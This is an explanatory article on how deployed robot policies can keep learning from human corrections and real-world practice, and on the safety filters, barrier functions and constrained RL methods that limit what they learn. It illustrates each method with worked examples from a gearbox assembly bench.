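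1. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and can write code, picks out the things that matter, here the gripper and the tray. The system tracks each as a set of points in space.
2. The model writes a short program. One part, the gate, specifies when the correction applies, such as after the arm has released a gear. Another part is a cost that measures how bad a position is, such as how far the gripper reaches over the tray.
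3. The system checks the program against the recording. The score has to be higher just before the takeover than while she was in control. If it isn't, the model revises the program.
4. During later work, the program steps in when the score rises above a level taken from the moments before her takeover. The VLA proposes several movements, the system predicts where each would carry the points, and the robot makes the one with the lowest cost.

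The VLA's parameters never change. An engineer could read the program, or switch it off if it caused trouble. Both are much harder when training has spread a correction across billions of parameters.

After three to six corrections per task, robots using the method completed an average of 61.0% of the stages in three real-world tasks, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In a simulated task with a coffee mug, the new method succeeded 84% of the time after eight corrections. Fine-tuning the VLA on corrections, in the style of HG-DAgger, gave a 28% success rate, though the paper gives conflicting counts of how many corrections that took. Fine-tuning helped when the robot started from the set-up in which a person had corrected it, but not in new positions and scenes. Bahety and colleagues also used one correction to teach the system to avoid a coffee machine's steam handle, then drove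 the arm towards the handle in ten new scenes. The system detected the danger and avoided the collision every time.

A clumsy rescue does less harm here, because the robot learns the reason for it instead of copying the path. But the checks can't guarantee that the program captures what the person meant, and a wrong guess would carry over to new scenes as easily as a right one. The programs also describe positions, not contact forces, so they can express "keep clear of the tray" but not "you're pressing too hard", and pressing too hard is what chips gears on this bench. Finally, the robot can recover only if one of the proposed movements would work.

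### Corrections as evidence about a constraint

*BEE* combines corrections with RL. A frozen VLA proposes a movement, and a small trainable policy adjusts it to earn more reward. A separate correction model predicts how the operator would have changed the proposal, and how consistent she tends to be in each part of the movement. For part $d$, such as the angle of one joint at one moment, it predicts a corrected value $\hat a_d$ and a spread $\sigma_d$. Training then tries to keep the adjusted movement $a$ within

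$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{(a_d - \hat a_d)^2}{\sigma_d^2} \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $D$ is the number of parts and $\varepsilon$ a fixed bound. Where the operator always makes much the same correction, $\sigma_d$ is small and the policy has to stay close to it. Where her corrections vary, the policy has more freedom to find something better. On the phone-charging task, the spread differed about threefold between the most and least consistent joints. Because the formula squares the spread, the same departure costs roughly nine times as much at the most consistent joint.

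Zhao and colleagues tested *BEE* on three real tasks (charging a phone, hanging up a snack packet and laying a cloth over a frame) and one simulated task. Its success rate averaged 91.2%. RLT, which also adjusts a frozen VLA but replaces the VLA's proposal with each correction, averaged 57.5%, and DSRL, which takes no corrections, averaged 42.1%. The largest gain came on the snack packet, where the original VLA never succeeded and *BEE* reached 85.0%. Part of *BEE*'s lead comes from learning faster, since RLT reached 96.7% on phone charging when it had about three times as much data. The phone and cloth figures count only the final, delicate phase of each job.

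*BEE* reports that its arm moved smoothly from the first attempts, while RLT's visibly jittered early in training. That difference would matter to someone working within the arm's reach, but the paper doesn't measure it. Training enforces the constraint through a penalty, and on phone charging the policy still broke it some of the time late in training, so the constraint is not a safety limit.

*BEE* addresses the complaint about copied faults better than the one about never surpassing the teacher. Zhao and colleagues compared its method with others but not with the operator working alone, so they have not shown that it outperforms her. If it did, the reward would be the reason. On the phone task, the operator pressed a button when the charger was in, and the policy could search for movements that led to that signal more reliably than hers did. During training, she still controlled the robot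 for 12.2% of the steps on the phone task and 65.3% on the cloth task.

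## The case for letting deployed robots learn by trial

A supervisor can show the arm how to free a jammed gear, but she will struggle to make it work faster than she does. In $\pi^*_{0.6}$, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) point out that taking over partway through a task is disruptive, that even experts are inconsistent in their corrections, and that corrections do little to improve subtler qualities such as overall speed. They use corrections to fix the big mistakes and let the robot learn the rest by practising the real task, with a reward for doing it well.

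Physical Intelligence argues that robots need more than demonstrations to do real work. In the company's experience, it isn't hard to get a robot to succeed half the time from demonstrations alone, but it is very hard to get it to succeed every time at a person's pace. An arm that jammed half of the 1,920 gears it handled in a shift would be useless on the gearbox bench.

Practice at work also produces a record of real failures. Plain imitation can't use failed attempts, because the robot would copy them, but RL can use them to make the same failures less likely. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Learning while Deploying* that one robot meets only a small part of what a fleet meets. If fifty gearbox arms share a policy, a kind of jam that each arm has once a month happens somewhere in the fleet more than once a day.

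HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu, Wu and Levine published in *Science Robotics* in 2025, combines this kind of practice with human corrections. The policy starts from a few demonstrations, and the robot then practices a single task on real hardware while a person stands ready to take over. The system stores the person's corrections with the robot's own attempts and evaluates both by their results, so the policy can move away from a clumsy correction if another action earns more reward. According to Wang and colleagues, the approach learns difficult manipulation tasks quickly but trains a new policy from scratch for each one.

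### RECAP: grading movements by what followed

RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies", starts from a VLA instead. Physical Intelligence released it in November 2025, and Amin and colleagues presented it at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026. They used it to train the model $\pi^*_{0.6}$.

Robots attempt a task, sometimes alone and sometimes with an operator who can take over, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. A robot that gets 50 commands a second receives 10,000 in a 200-second attempt, and one label at the end doesn't show which commands mattered. RECAP therefore trains a second network, the value function $V$, to predict from the camera images and the instruction how the rest of the attempt will go. The reward is −1 for every step, with a large extra penalty if the attempt fails. Before rescaling,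 $V$ is therefore minus the number of steps left in an attempt that is going to succeed, and it should drop when a gear jams.

RECAP then calculates the advantage of each movement, which measures how much better things went than $V$ had predicted:

$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, and $N$ is 50 steps, or one second. Suppose the arm on the gearbox bench has just seated a gear and $V$ predicts 400 more steps until the gearbox is finished. If the arm withdraws to the right as usual, $V$ predicts 350 steps a second later, so the advantage is $-50 - 350 + 400 = 0$. If it swings left over the tray and $V$ then predicts 310, the advantage is $-50 - 310 + 400 = 40$. RECAP would count the swing as an improvement, because the reward counts steps and has no term for the worker's hand.

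The last step is to condition the policy on the advantage. During training, each movement comes with a text label, "Advantage: positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" if not. The policy learns what both kinds of movement look like, and at work the robot always gets the positive label. This lets RECAP train on every attempt, including the bad ones. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the new data counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was reliable but slow, they set it so that only about 10% did.

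RECAP always labels human corrections as positive, which assumes that the operator corrects well. The phone-charging experiment in which training on corrections lowered AgiBot's success rate suggests that operators won't always do so. RECAP is partly protected because its policy also learns from the robot's own successes. It also restarts training from the original pretrained model in every round, which the researchers found helped avoid drift.

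The tests covered espresso making, laundry folding and assembling cardboard boxes for a factory. The main measure was throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. Adding data from the robots' own work more than doubled throughput for espresso and for a varied laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model trained on demonstrations of the task. The final policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry.

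Throughput on the T-shirts and shorts rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 attempts each, without any human corrections, so practice alone can make a robot faster. In box assembly, throughput fell after the first round and reached twice its starting level only after the second. A factory that installed each new policy immediately would have had a slower robot until the second round finished.

Practice can also remove a particular fault. The researchers laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of about 600 attempts each, the policy folded it correctly 97% of the time. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether human corrections contributed. On the gearbox bench, the same process could remove the swing over the tray, but someone would have to label every attempt that included the swing as a failure.

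$\pi^*_{0.6}$ also made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These runs show impressive endurance, though the paper doesn't report how many drinks the robot made or spoiled. RECAP changes the policy only between batches of data, so engineers could test each version before deploying it, as in Boston Dynamics' release cycle.

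Amin and colleagues report no counts of collisions, damage or near misses. An espresso attempt counted as a failure if the robot dropped the portafilter (the handled metal basket that holds the ground coffee), spilled the coffee or ran out of time. Most failures in box assembly were timeouts, which are harmless. The paper does not break down the espresso failures by cause, and a café would want to know how many involved hot coffee.

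### Learning While Deploying: sixteen robots and one policy

RECAP produced its best results with a separate policy for each task. Learning While Deploying, which researchers at AgiBot and the Shanghai Innovation Institute published in May 2026, trains a single policy for all tasks while the robots work. It runs on the infrastructure of AgiBot's earlier system, SOP, but replaces imitation with RL.

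The fleet had 16 two-armed robots. Four restocked groceries, which involved filling shelves, returning misplaced items, opening a freezer door and loading cartons into a cooler. The other 12 worked in groups of three on longer jobs: brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes into a box. These jobs each took three to five minutes and had five to eight stages.

Training began with 652.5 hours of stored data. Just over half were successful demonstrations, and the rest came from earlier policies and from sessions in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. About a third of the total was failure data. The fleet then worked for four hours, adding about 60 robot-hours of experience. A central computer trained the policy on an even mix of old and new data and sent out a new version every 50 training steps, which each robot loaded between attempts. Operators could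 take over to correct an attempt, although the paper doesn't report how often they did.

The reward was 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for anything else. The system used these rewards to train a critic, a network that estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of making movement $a$ in situation $s$, which here is roughly the chance that the attempt will succeed. But a fleet's data is very mixed. If one way of gripping a teapot works well but appears in only a tenth of the recordings, an average over all of them hides it.

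Wang and colleagues therefore had another network predict the whole spread of $Q$ values for the recorded movements in each situation. Training then used a value from the upper part of that spread to estimate how well the robot could do from there. During the four hours, this value was the 90th percentile when the prediction was certain and moved down towards the 60th as certainty fell. A version that predicted only a single number scored 0.78 on the long tasks, compared with 0.91 for the full method.

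The team compared the result with plain imitation, RECAP and HG-DAgger, the method in which a supervisor decides when to take over.

| Method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning While Deploying, before the four hours | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning While Deploying, after the four hours | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

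Every method except plain imitation nearly solved the grocery tasks, so the long tasks are more informative. The policy finished the long tasks 23.75 seconds sooner on average than the imitation policy, with fewer hesitations and retries. On the tea task, HG-DAgger scored 0.60, slightly below plain imitation's 0.64, and the researchers suspect the operators' corrections were inconsistent.

The comparison between methods isn't entirely even, because AgiBot's researchers adapted RECAP to eight tasks themselves, and Physical Intelligence might have tuned it differently. Their version also had two rounds of about 60 robot-hours, twice as much new practice as Learning While Deploying, but it didn't have the stored failures. The rise from 0.79 to 0.91 is better evidence for learning at work, because it compares the same method before and after the four hours.

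The long-task scores also give credit for each stage, with half a point for a stage that needed one retry or had a small flaw. A robot that fails one of eight stages outright still scores 0.875, even if that failure means the customer gets no tea. A score of 0.91 therefore doesn't mean the robot completed 91% of its jobs.

Wang and colleagues report no counts of collisions, damage or near misses, though their robots poured hot water and cut fruit. They list as a limitation that their method doesn't explicitly model safety during execution. Even a clean record from so short a trial would have left a lot of doubt. If 60 robot-hours passed without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as one every 20 hours, at the 95% confidence level. A fleet of 16 robots with that rate would have a collision about every 75 minutes.

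Sharing a policy also spreads its faults. In an eight-hour run with all 16 robots, an attempt's data typically took 41 seconds to reach the central computer, and a new policy typically took 38 seconds to reach a robot. If one gearbox arm learned to swing over the tray because it helped, the other arms could soon be doing it beside workers who had never seen it.

### Getting better at tasks the robot has not practised

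A factory that changes its gears every month would benefit if a robot's practice with one gear helped it with the next. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens. In each round, they held the policy fixed while it made several attempts at every training task, then used the pooled data to improve it. They tested it on those tasks and on others it had never practised.

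The simplest method was to fine-tune the policy on its successful attempts. Another left the policy unchanged but had it propose several movements each time, and a critic picked the one with the highest estimated value, $Q$. A third trained the policy itself to produce movements that the critic rated highly. When the training tasks were varied enough, all three methods helped with tasks the policy had not practised, but the two with a critic helped substantially more, and training the policy with the critic worked best. The main comparison used MolmoSpaces, a collection of simulated scenes, where the critic-based methods, unlike fine-tuning on successes, also prevented the policy from forgetting what it could already do.

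The number and variety of training tasks both mattered. The tasks had to require different solutions, so practising on twenty gears that all go on with the same straight push would probably help less than practising on a few that need turning, tilting or pressing. New tasks also have to be related to the training tasks. Korniak and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect improvement on arbitrary tasks.

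Learning that carries over from one task to another lowers the factory's costs, but it makes the arm harder to predict. If practice with gears improves the way the arm fits covers, a worker at a bench where nobody has been training anything could find that her robot moves differently from the day before.

### FIND: practising without someone to tidy up

Learning by trial takes a lot of human work besides steering the robot. After each attempt, somebody has to put the parts back and record whether it worked. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, FIND, meant to remove most of this work. FIND looks for something useful to practise in whatever scene the last attempt left, instead of restoring the scene.

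The robot has a list of eight tasks in four pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging a mug on a stand and taking it off. A vision-language model looks at the table and works out which tasks are possible. FIND then picks among them at random, with more weight on the ones that have been going badly. If $\hat p_i$ is the success rate over the last 20 attempts at task $i$, its weight is

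$$w_i = \max(\epsilon,\, 1 - \hat p_i),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps mastered tasks from disappearing altogether. If three tasks are possible and their recent success rates are 90%, 60% and 50%, FIND picks them with probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%. After the attempt, the vision-language model compares pictures from before and after and decides whether it worked. The researchers used GPT-5.6 Terra, which agreed with human judges on all 100 picture pairs in a separate test.

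Over five training runs, the average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%, according to people who judged the attempts independently. In one run with six hours of practice, the robot made 456 attempts, and a person had to rearrange the scene 30 times. In 21 cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, in 7 it had wedged objects together, and in 2 an object had ended up out of reach. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. Rearranging the scene 30 times is much less work than resetting it 456 times, but after training the robot still failed more than a quarter of the time on average.

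Practising pairs of tasks that undo each other suits opening and closing a drawer better than factory assembly. The arm could practise putting a gear on and taking it off, but if it chips one of the gear's teeth, it can't reverse the damage. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may not extend to tasks that leave the robot with nothing useful to do next.

Their 30 interventions were the times when practice could not continue until someone had tidied up. The paper doesn't report collisions, damage or near misses, so this count doesn't measure safety. If the gripper hit the drawer hard and the drawer still opened, the attempt would count as a success.

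### What keeps the behaviour in place

None of these systems lets the policy change without restraint. A critic is most reliable for movements like those in its data, and a policy that strays too far may end up chasing the critic's mistakes. Learning While Deploying therefore ties the new policy to a reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the policy that the team trained on demonstrations before any RL. For each situation $s$, the method aims for the policy that maximises

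$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average value of the policy's movements. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far its probabilities have moved from those of the reference, and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving. The solution is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big).$$

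Each movement's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with the movement's value, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the arm can seat the new gear with a gentle push or a hard one. The demonstrators nearly always pushed gently, so the reference gives the hard push a probability of 0.01 and the gentle push 0.99. The gentle push jams half the time, so its $Q$ is 0.5. The hard push always seats the gear, so its $Q$ is 1.0, but it would injure a finger caught between the gear and the shaft. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the hard push gets a weight of $0.01 \times e^{10} \approx 220$ and the gentle push $0.99 \times e^{5} \approx 147$. The new probability of a hard push is $220/(220+147)$, or 0.60.

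| Policy | Probability of a hard push | Hard pushes in a shift of 1,920 gears |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.01 | 19 |
| New policy, $\lambda = 2$ | 0.013 | 25 |
| New policy, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.03 | 51 |
| New policy, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.60 | about 1,150 |

The same formula can therefore leave the arm's behaviour almost unchanged or turn a rare movement into its usual one. Wang and colleagues used $\lambda = 2$, which is cautious for any single choice. But their robots choose a new movement about once a second, so a five-minute task contains around 300 choices. Small shifts can add up to a large change in how the robot does the job.

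It also matters whether the reference stays fixed, as it does in Learning While Deploying. If engineers instead made each new policy the reference for the next, with the same $Q$ values, twenty rounds with $\lambda = 2$ would have the same effect as one round with $\lambda = 0.1$, and the probability of a hard push would reach 0.60. RECAP's reference moves because it is a mixture of human behaviour and all the policies that have collected data so far. RECAP also has a setting that strengthens the pull towards high-advantage movements after training, and Amin and colleagues warn that turning it up too far can cause "overly aggressive motions". They keep it moderate and rely mainly on the advantage threshold.

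FIND restricts the movements more directly. It leaves the VLA unchanged and adds a small policy that can adjust each of the VLA's movements only within a fixed bound. A gate allows the adjustment only if the critic predicts that it will improve the result by more than a set margin; otherwise, the robot makes the VLA's original movement. In the researchers' tests, the robot improved much less without the gate. But when the gripper is touching something, lowering it by even a few millimetres can turn a gentle push into a hard one. The gate would allow the harder push if the critic predicted that it would seat the gear.

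Staying close to the reference therefore does not guarantee safety. The reference already pushes hard 19 times a shift, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures changes in probability, not whether a movement could hurt someone. Hard pushes would become rarer than in the reference only if the critic assigned them a lower value than gentle ones. RECAP, Learning While Deploying and FIND all base their rewards on task success, and none includes a term for force.

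## The case for learning only inside enforced safety limits

An engineer could stop the hard pushes without changing the reward or $\lambda$ by putting a separate layer between the policy and the motors to cap the pushing force at, say, 30 newtons. The policy might still learn to command 1,150 hard pushes in a shift, but the arm would never push with more than 30 newtons.

Such a layer is a safety filter, and supporters of this view let the robot learn freely as long as one is in place. This suits on-the-job learning because the filter can stay the same when $\pi_k$ becomes $\pi_{k+1}$. Engineers can test the filter thoroughly once and then let the policy change every minute, without predicting what it will learn. But building the filter requires a definition of harm and a model of how harm comes about.

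### Safe sets and safety filters

A filter that waited until the robot was about to break a limit would often act too late. Suppose the arm has to stay at least 0.5 m from the worker. It is 0.7 m away, so it hasn't broken the limit, but it is moving towards her at 0.8 m/s. If it can slow by only 1 m/s each second, it needs 0.32 m to stop and will end up 0.38 m from her. More generally, a robot can be some distance from an obstacle and still be unable to avoid it, because of the robot's speed or orientation or the obstacle's own movement (Derajić, 2026, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*).

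The safe set therefore has to exclude states like this one as well as those in which harm is already happening. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of states controlled-invariant if, from every state in it, the robot can act so that it is certain to stay in the set. The safe set, $\Omega^*$, is the largest controlled-invariant set that contains no failures. An ideal filter allows an action if every possible outcome lies in $\Omega^*$, and otherwise substitutes an action that meets this condition.

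Reachability analysis computes the safe set by working backwards from the failures. It assigns each state $s$ a value

$$V(s) = \min\big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\big\},$$

where $\ell(s)$ is the current margin, here the distance minus 0.5 m, and $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$. $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on, and the safe set contains the states where $V$ is at least zero. In the example above, $\ell$ is 0.2 m but $V$ is −0.12 m. Computing $V$ exactly on a grid stops being practical above about six continuous dimensions, according to Oh and colleagues. An arm with seven joints has 14, a position and a speed for each joint, before anyone adds the worker.

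Shielding applies the same idea to a simplified model of the world. Engineers divide the situation into a finite number of states, such as "hand in the tray" and "hand away from the tray", and work out which actions are safe in each. To use a control barrier function, as *CBF-RL* does, they instead need a formula $h$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter then limits how fast $h$ may fall when it is near zero.

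### A limit on approach speed, and a person who moves

For the arm and the worker, an obvious formula is $h = d - 0.5$, where $d$ is the distance between them in metres. The barrier condition that Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, use comes down in this case to

$$\dot h + \alpha h \geq 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a number the engineer chooses, here 1 per second. To keep the example simple, assume that the arm can change speed instantly. If the worker stands still, $h$ falls at the arm's approach speed $v$, so the condition becomes $v \leq \alpha(d - 0.5)$.

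When the arm is 0.7 m from the worker, it may approach at no more than 0.2 m/s. If the policy proposes 0.8 m/s, the filter cuts it to 0.2 m/s, the smallest change that satisfies the condition. The limit falls as the arm gets closer. If the arm keeps moving at the limit, it is 0.57 m from the worker after one second and 0.51 m after three, but it never gets closer than 0.5 m. Movements that don't reduce the distance pass through unchanged, so the policy can still explore them.

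If the worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, her movement also reduces $h$, and the condition becomes $v \leq \alpha(d - 0.5) - 1.6$.

| Distance | Highest approach speed, worker standing still | Highest approach speed, worker walking towards the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.0 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 2.1 m | 1.6 m/s | 0 |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | −1.1 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m/s | −1.4 m/s |

A negative speed means the arm has to retreat. At 0.7 m, it would have to back away at 1.4 m/s, which an arm bolted to a bench can't keep up for long. A formula counts as a control barrier function only if, in every state of the safe region, the robot has an action that satisfies the condition. So $d - 0.5$ isn't a control barrier function for this arm and a walking worker.

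If the engineer had programmed the filter for a person who stands still, it would go on allowing the arm to approach at 0.2 m/s, and the two would be closer than 0.5 m after about 0.12 seconds. This would happen even though the mathematics was correct, because the model of the worker would be wrong. If the filter instead had to allow for her suddenly walking towards the arm at any moment, the arm could never approach her from within 2.1 m, and on a shared bench she is always closer than that.

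The engineer could instead count a stationary arm as safe even if someone walks into it. The filter would then only have to stop the arm before a person reaches it. If stopping takes 0.3 seconds, a worker walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.48 m before the arm is still, and the filter has to allow for that as well as the arm's stopping distance. This limit is more practical, but it is a weaker guarantee than "the arm will never come within half a metre of you".

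### SafeOpt: widening a region that is known to be safe

The engineer doesn't know what force would chip a tooth on the new gear, so she can't set the limit in advance. SafeOpt finds such limits by experiment, starting from a setting known to be safe. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause built on it to tune the controllers of four-rotor drones in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015).

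Each setting $a$ has an unknown performance $J(a)$ and counts as safe if $J(a)$ is at least $J_{\min}$. SafeOpt uses the results so far to fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the performance of every untested setting and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. A setting joins the safe region once even a pessimistic prediction for it is above $J_{\min}$. For the next experiment, SafeOpt considers only settings in that region that might beat the best one so far or help enlarge the region, and picks the one whose performance is most uncertain.

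Suppose the arm seats gears safely at 20 newtons with a quality score of 0.8, and the lowest acceptable score is 0.5. For simplicity, this example replaces the Gaussian process with a fixed assumption that each extra newton can lower the score by at most 0.05. Every force up to 26 newtons is then safe to try. If the arm tries 26 newtons and scores 0.75, the safe range extends to 31. The robot extends this range by trying only forces that the model already predicts are safe.

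This fails if the score drops far more steeply than the model allows. For example, if gear teeth hold perfectly up to 28 newtons and then snap, the arm may chip a gear at 30 newtons while appearing to stay inside the safe region. Oh and colleagues note that methods of this kind offer safety with high probability, not certainty, and that Gaussian processes scale poorly. These methods are better suited to tuning a few numbers, such as force and speed, than the billions of parameters in a VLA.

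### Does a filter make the robot worse at its job?

Oh and colleagues prove that a filter doesn't have to slow learning down or limit how good the robot can get, although many researchers have assumed that it does. They compare two problems. In one, the robot has to find the best policy among those whose probability of ever causing a failure is exactly zero. In the other, the policy may propose any action $a$, but each action passes through a perfect filter $\phi$ before it reaches the motors. A perfect filter always outputs a safe action and leaves actions that are already safe unchanged.

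Whatever the policy proposes during training, the robot stays in the safe set. An RL algorithm that would converge on an ordinary problem of this type also converges with the filter in place. And if the trained policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible result in the filtered problem, then

$$V^{\pi_{\text{exec}}}(s) \geq V^*(s) - \varepsilon$$

for every state $s$ in the safe set. Here $V^{\pi_{\text{exec}}}$ is the expected total reward of the policy and filter running together, with later rewards counting for less, and $V^*$ is the most that any perfectly safe policy could earn.

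A perfect filter never alters a safe action, so the robot can still follow every safe policy, including the best one. The filter also replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, so the robot can only behave safely. The two problems therefore offer the same choice of behaviour. The policy needs no information about the filter, because the filter is effectively part of the robot's environment.

The proof assumes that training starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, that the world's rules stay the same, and that a perfect filter exists. An engineer at the gearbox bench would struggle to meet the last two assumptions. The rules change when a worker gets used to the arm and starts to move differently. A filter will block some useful movements if its safe set is too small, and let harmful ones through if the set is too large. The theorem also describes the end result of learning, but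 not how many gears the arm will fumble on the way.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car, which had to drive past four pillars to a goal in one task and follow a circle inside a square wall in the other. The more reliable filter simulated each proposed action, followed by a learned backup manoeuvre. It allowed the action only if the car could still reach a known safe state, such as a standstill, within a fixed time. With this filter, the car never hit a pillar or crossed the wall in five training runs per task. The other filter relied on a neural network's estimate of $V$ and allowed some violations, though fewer than either method without a filter. With both filters, the final policies did at least as well as those trained without one, and the more reliable filter also made learning faster on the circle task.

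The look-ahead filter worked so well partly because stopping is always safe for that car and a simulator was available to predict its movements. For a real arm, the filter would have to predict movements using an imperfect model. Stopping also isn't always safe for an arm, because it might stop with someone's finger pinned under the gear.

Oh and colleagues recommend using the same filter in training and at work, whereas *CBF-RL* removes it after training. An engineer who wants the guarantee has to leave the filter on the robot permanently.

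### Robots that get stuck

A filter that keeps a robot safe can also stop it from finishing its job. Suppose a toolbox stands between the arm and the shaft, and the policy always moves the arm straight toward the shaft. The filter removes the part of the movement that would hit the toolbox. If the arm is approaching head-on, that is the whole movement, so the arm stops in front of the toolbox and stays there while the policy keeps outputting the same movement.

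Chen and colleagues call such a sticking point an undesired equilibrium. They note that adding a filter to a controller that always reaches its target on its own can create several of them, and that some attract the robot from nearby positions, so a small nudge won't free it. Filters can also make a robot loop endlessly or move further and further away. When the robot has to go around an obstacle, the best an engineer can achieve is a single sticking point that the robot can escape with a slight disturbance.

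How much of this trouble a given safety limit causes depends on the controller and the filter's settings. Chen and colleagues therefore tune the two together. They simulate many runs from different starting positions, penalise those that stay far from the target, and adjust the controller, the number $\alpha$ and the weights that define a "small" change to an action. In their numerical experiments, this removed some of the sticking points that attract the robot, and the filter still enforced the safety limit. But the method covers only linear systems with linear controllers, which are much simpler than a VLA steering an arm.

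Oh and colleagues describe another known problem, chattering, in which a policy keeps proposing an unsafe action and the filter keeps overriding it, so the robot jerks back and forth. On the gearbox bench, a stuck or chattering arm would still keep its guaranteed distance from the worker, but she wouldn't know what it was about to do. She might think it had broken down and lean in to look. If she was the obstacle, it might start moving again when she leaned back.

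### Limits on average harm

Constrained RL builds the limit into training instead of adding a layer at the end. The policy should earn as much reward as possible while its expected costs stay within set budgets:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_{j,t}\Big] \leq d_j \ \text{ for each } j.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $c_{j,t}$ is the cost of type $j$, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and $d_j$ is the budget, or limit, for that type of cost. The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less. Engineers need only a way to record when harm has happened, not a model of the robot or a formula for the safe set.

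In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this to VLAs. They defined the safety requirements, provoked a wide range of unsafe behaviour in training, and then used constrained RL to reduce it. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, points out that the budgets are part of the training objective, so the method needs no filter while the robot is working. According to Papernotes' summary of *SafeVLA*, the method cut the cost of safety violations by 83.58% on tasks where a robot moves around and handles objects, while task performance rose by 3.85%.

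Even a policy that stays within its limit on average collisions may not satisfy a co-worker. A robot that does 1,000 tasks a day can meet a limit of 0.01 collisions per task and still have ten collisions a day. The average also doesn't show when collisions happen. If the tray is askew in one task out of 100, the arm can hit the worker's hand every time it is askew and still meet the limit, as long as it causes no other collisions.

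A worker might accept one light collision a year. For a robot that does 1,000 tasks a day, 250 days a year, that is a limit of 0.000004 collisions per task. To show with 95% confidence that a policy meets this limit, the factory would have to run it unchanged for about 750,000 tasks, or three years, without a collision.

Oh and colleagues also object, more generally, that a limit on expected cost permits rare but catastrophic failures in individual runs. Some methods instead cap the average of the worst outcomes, or the expected cost at each step. These caps help with rare disasters, but they are still statistical and can't rule out a particular collision. *VLSA* (2025) objects that this kind of training makes safety a "soft objective" and leaves the robot's behaviour dependent on the model's output. It proposes adding a layer to the VLA that enforces safety at run time, without retraining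 the model.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) also builds safety into training, but without constantly trading reward against average cost. It trains a network to estimate the safe set from camera images, using safety scores from a vision-language model instead of human labels. The robot learns to pursue reward when it is well inside the safe set and to recover when it is near the edge. Across five benchmarks, this reduced total safety cost by an average of 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13. A factory would still need to know the number of collisions per thousand tasks, which a percentage reduction doesn't provide.

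### Recovery RL: a second policy for getting out of trouble

A network that estimates the danger ahead is called a safety critic. It resembles the critics that fleet systems use to predict success, except that it predicts harm. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, used one to decide when the robot should stop working on its task and get itself to safety. Their critic estimates

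$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big],$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the robot has broken a limit at step $t$ and 0 if not. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.9$, a violation that is certain to happen in 5 steps gives a risk of 0.59, and one that is 20 steps away gives 0.12. The engineer sets a threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$. If it is 0.3, the robot reacts to a certain violation about 11 steps ahead, which is roughly a second for an arm that makes ten movements a second.

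The robot has two policies. The task policy learns only to earn reward, and the recovery policy learns only to reduce the risk. At each step, the task policy proposes an action. If the action's estimated risk is at or below the threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the recovery policy acts. The critic and both policies keep learning as the robot works.

The task policy learns from the action it proposed, even when the recovery policy replaced it. If the task policy proposes swinging into the toolbox and the arm backs away instead, it records that its proposal led to backing away and earned no reward. It can then learn to stop proposing the swing. When Thananjeyan and colleagues left out this relabelling, the robot rarely succeeded. Their approach fits the later theorem by Oh and colleagues, in which the policy also treats the filter as part of the world.

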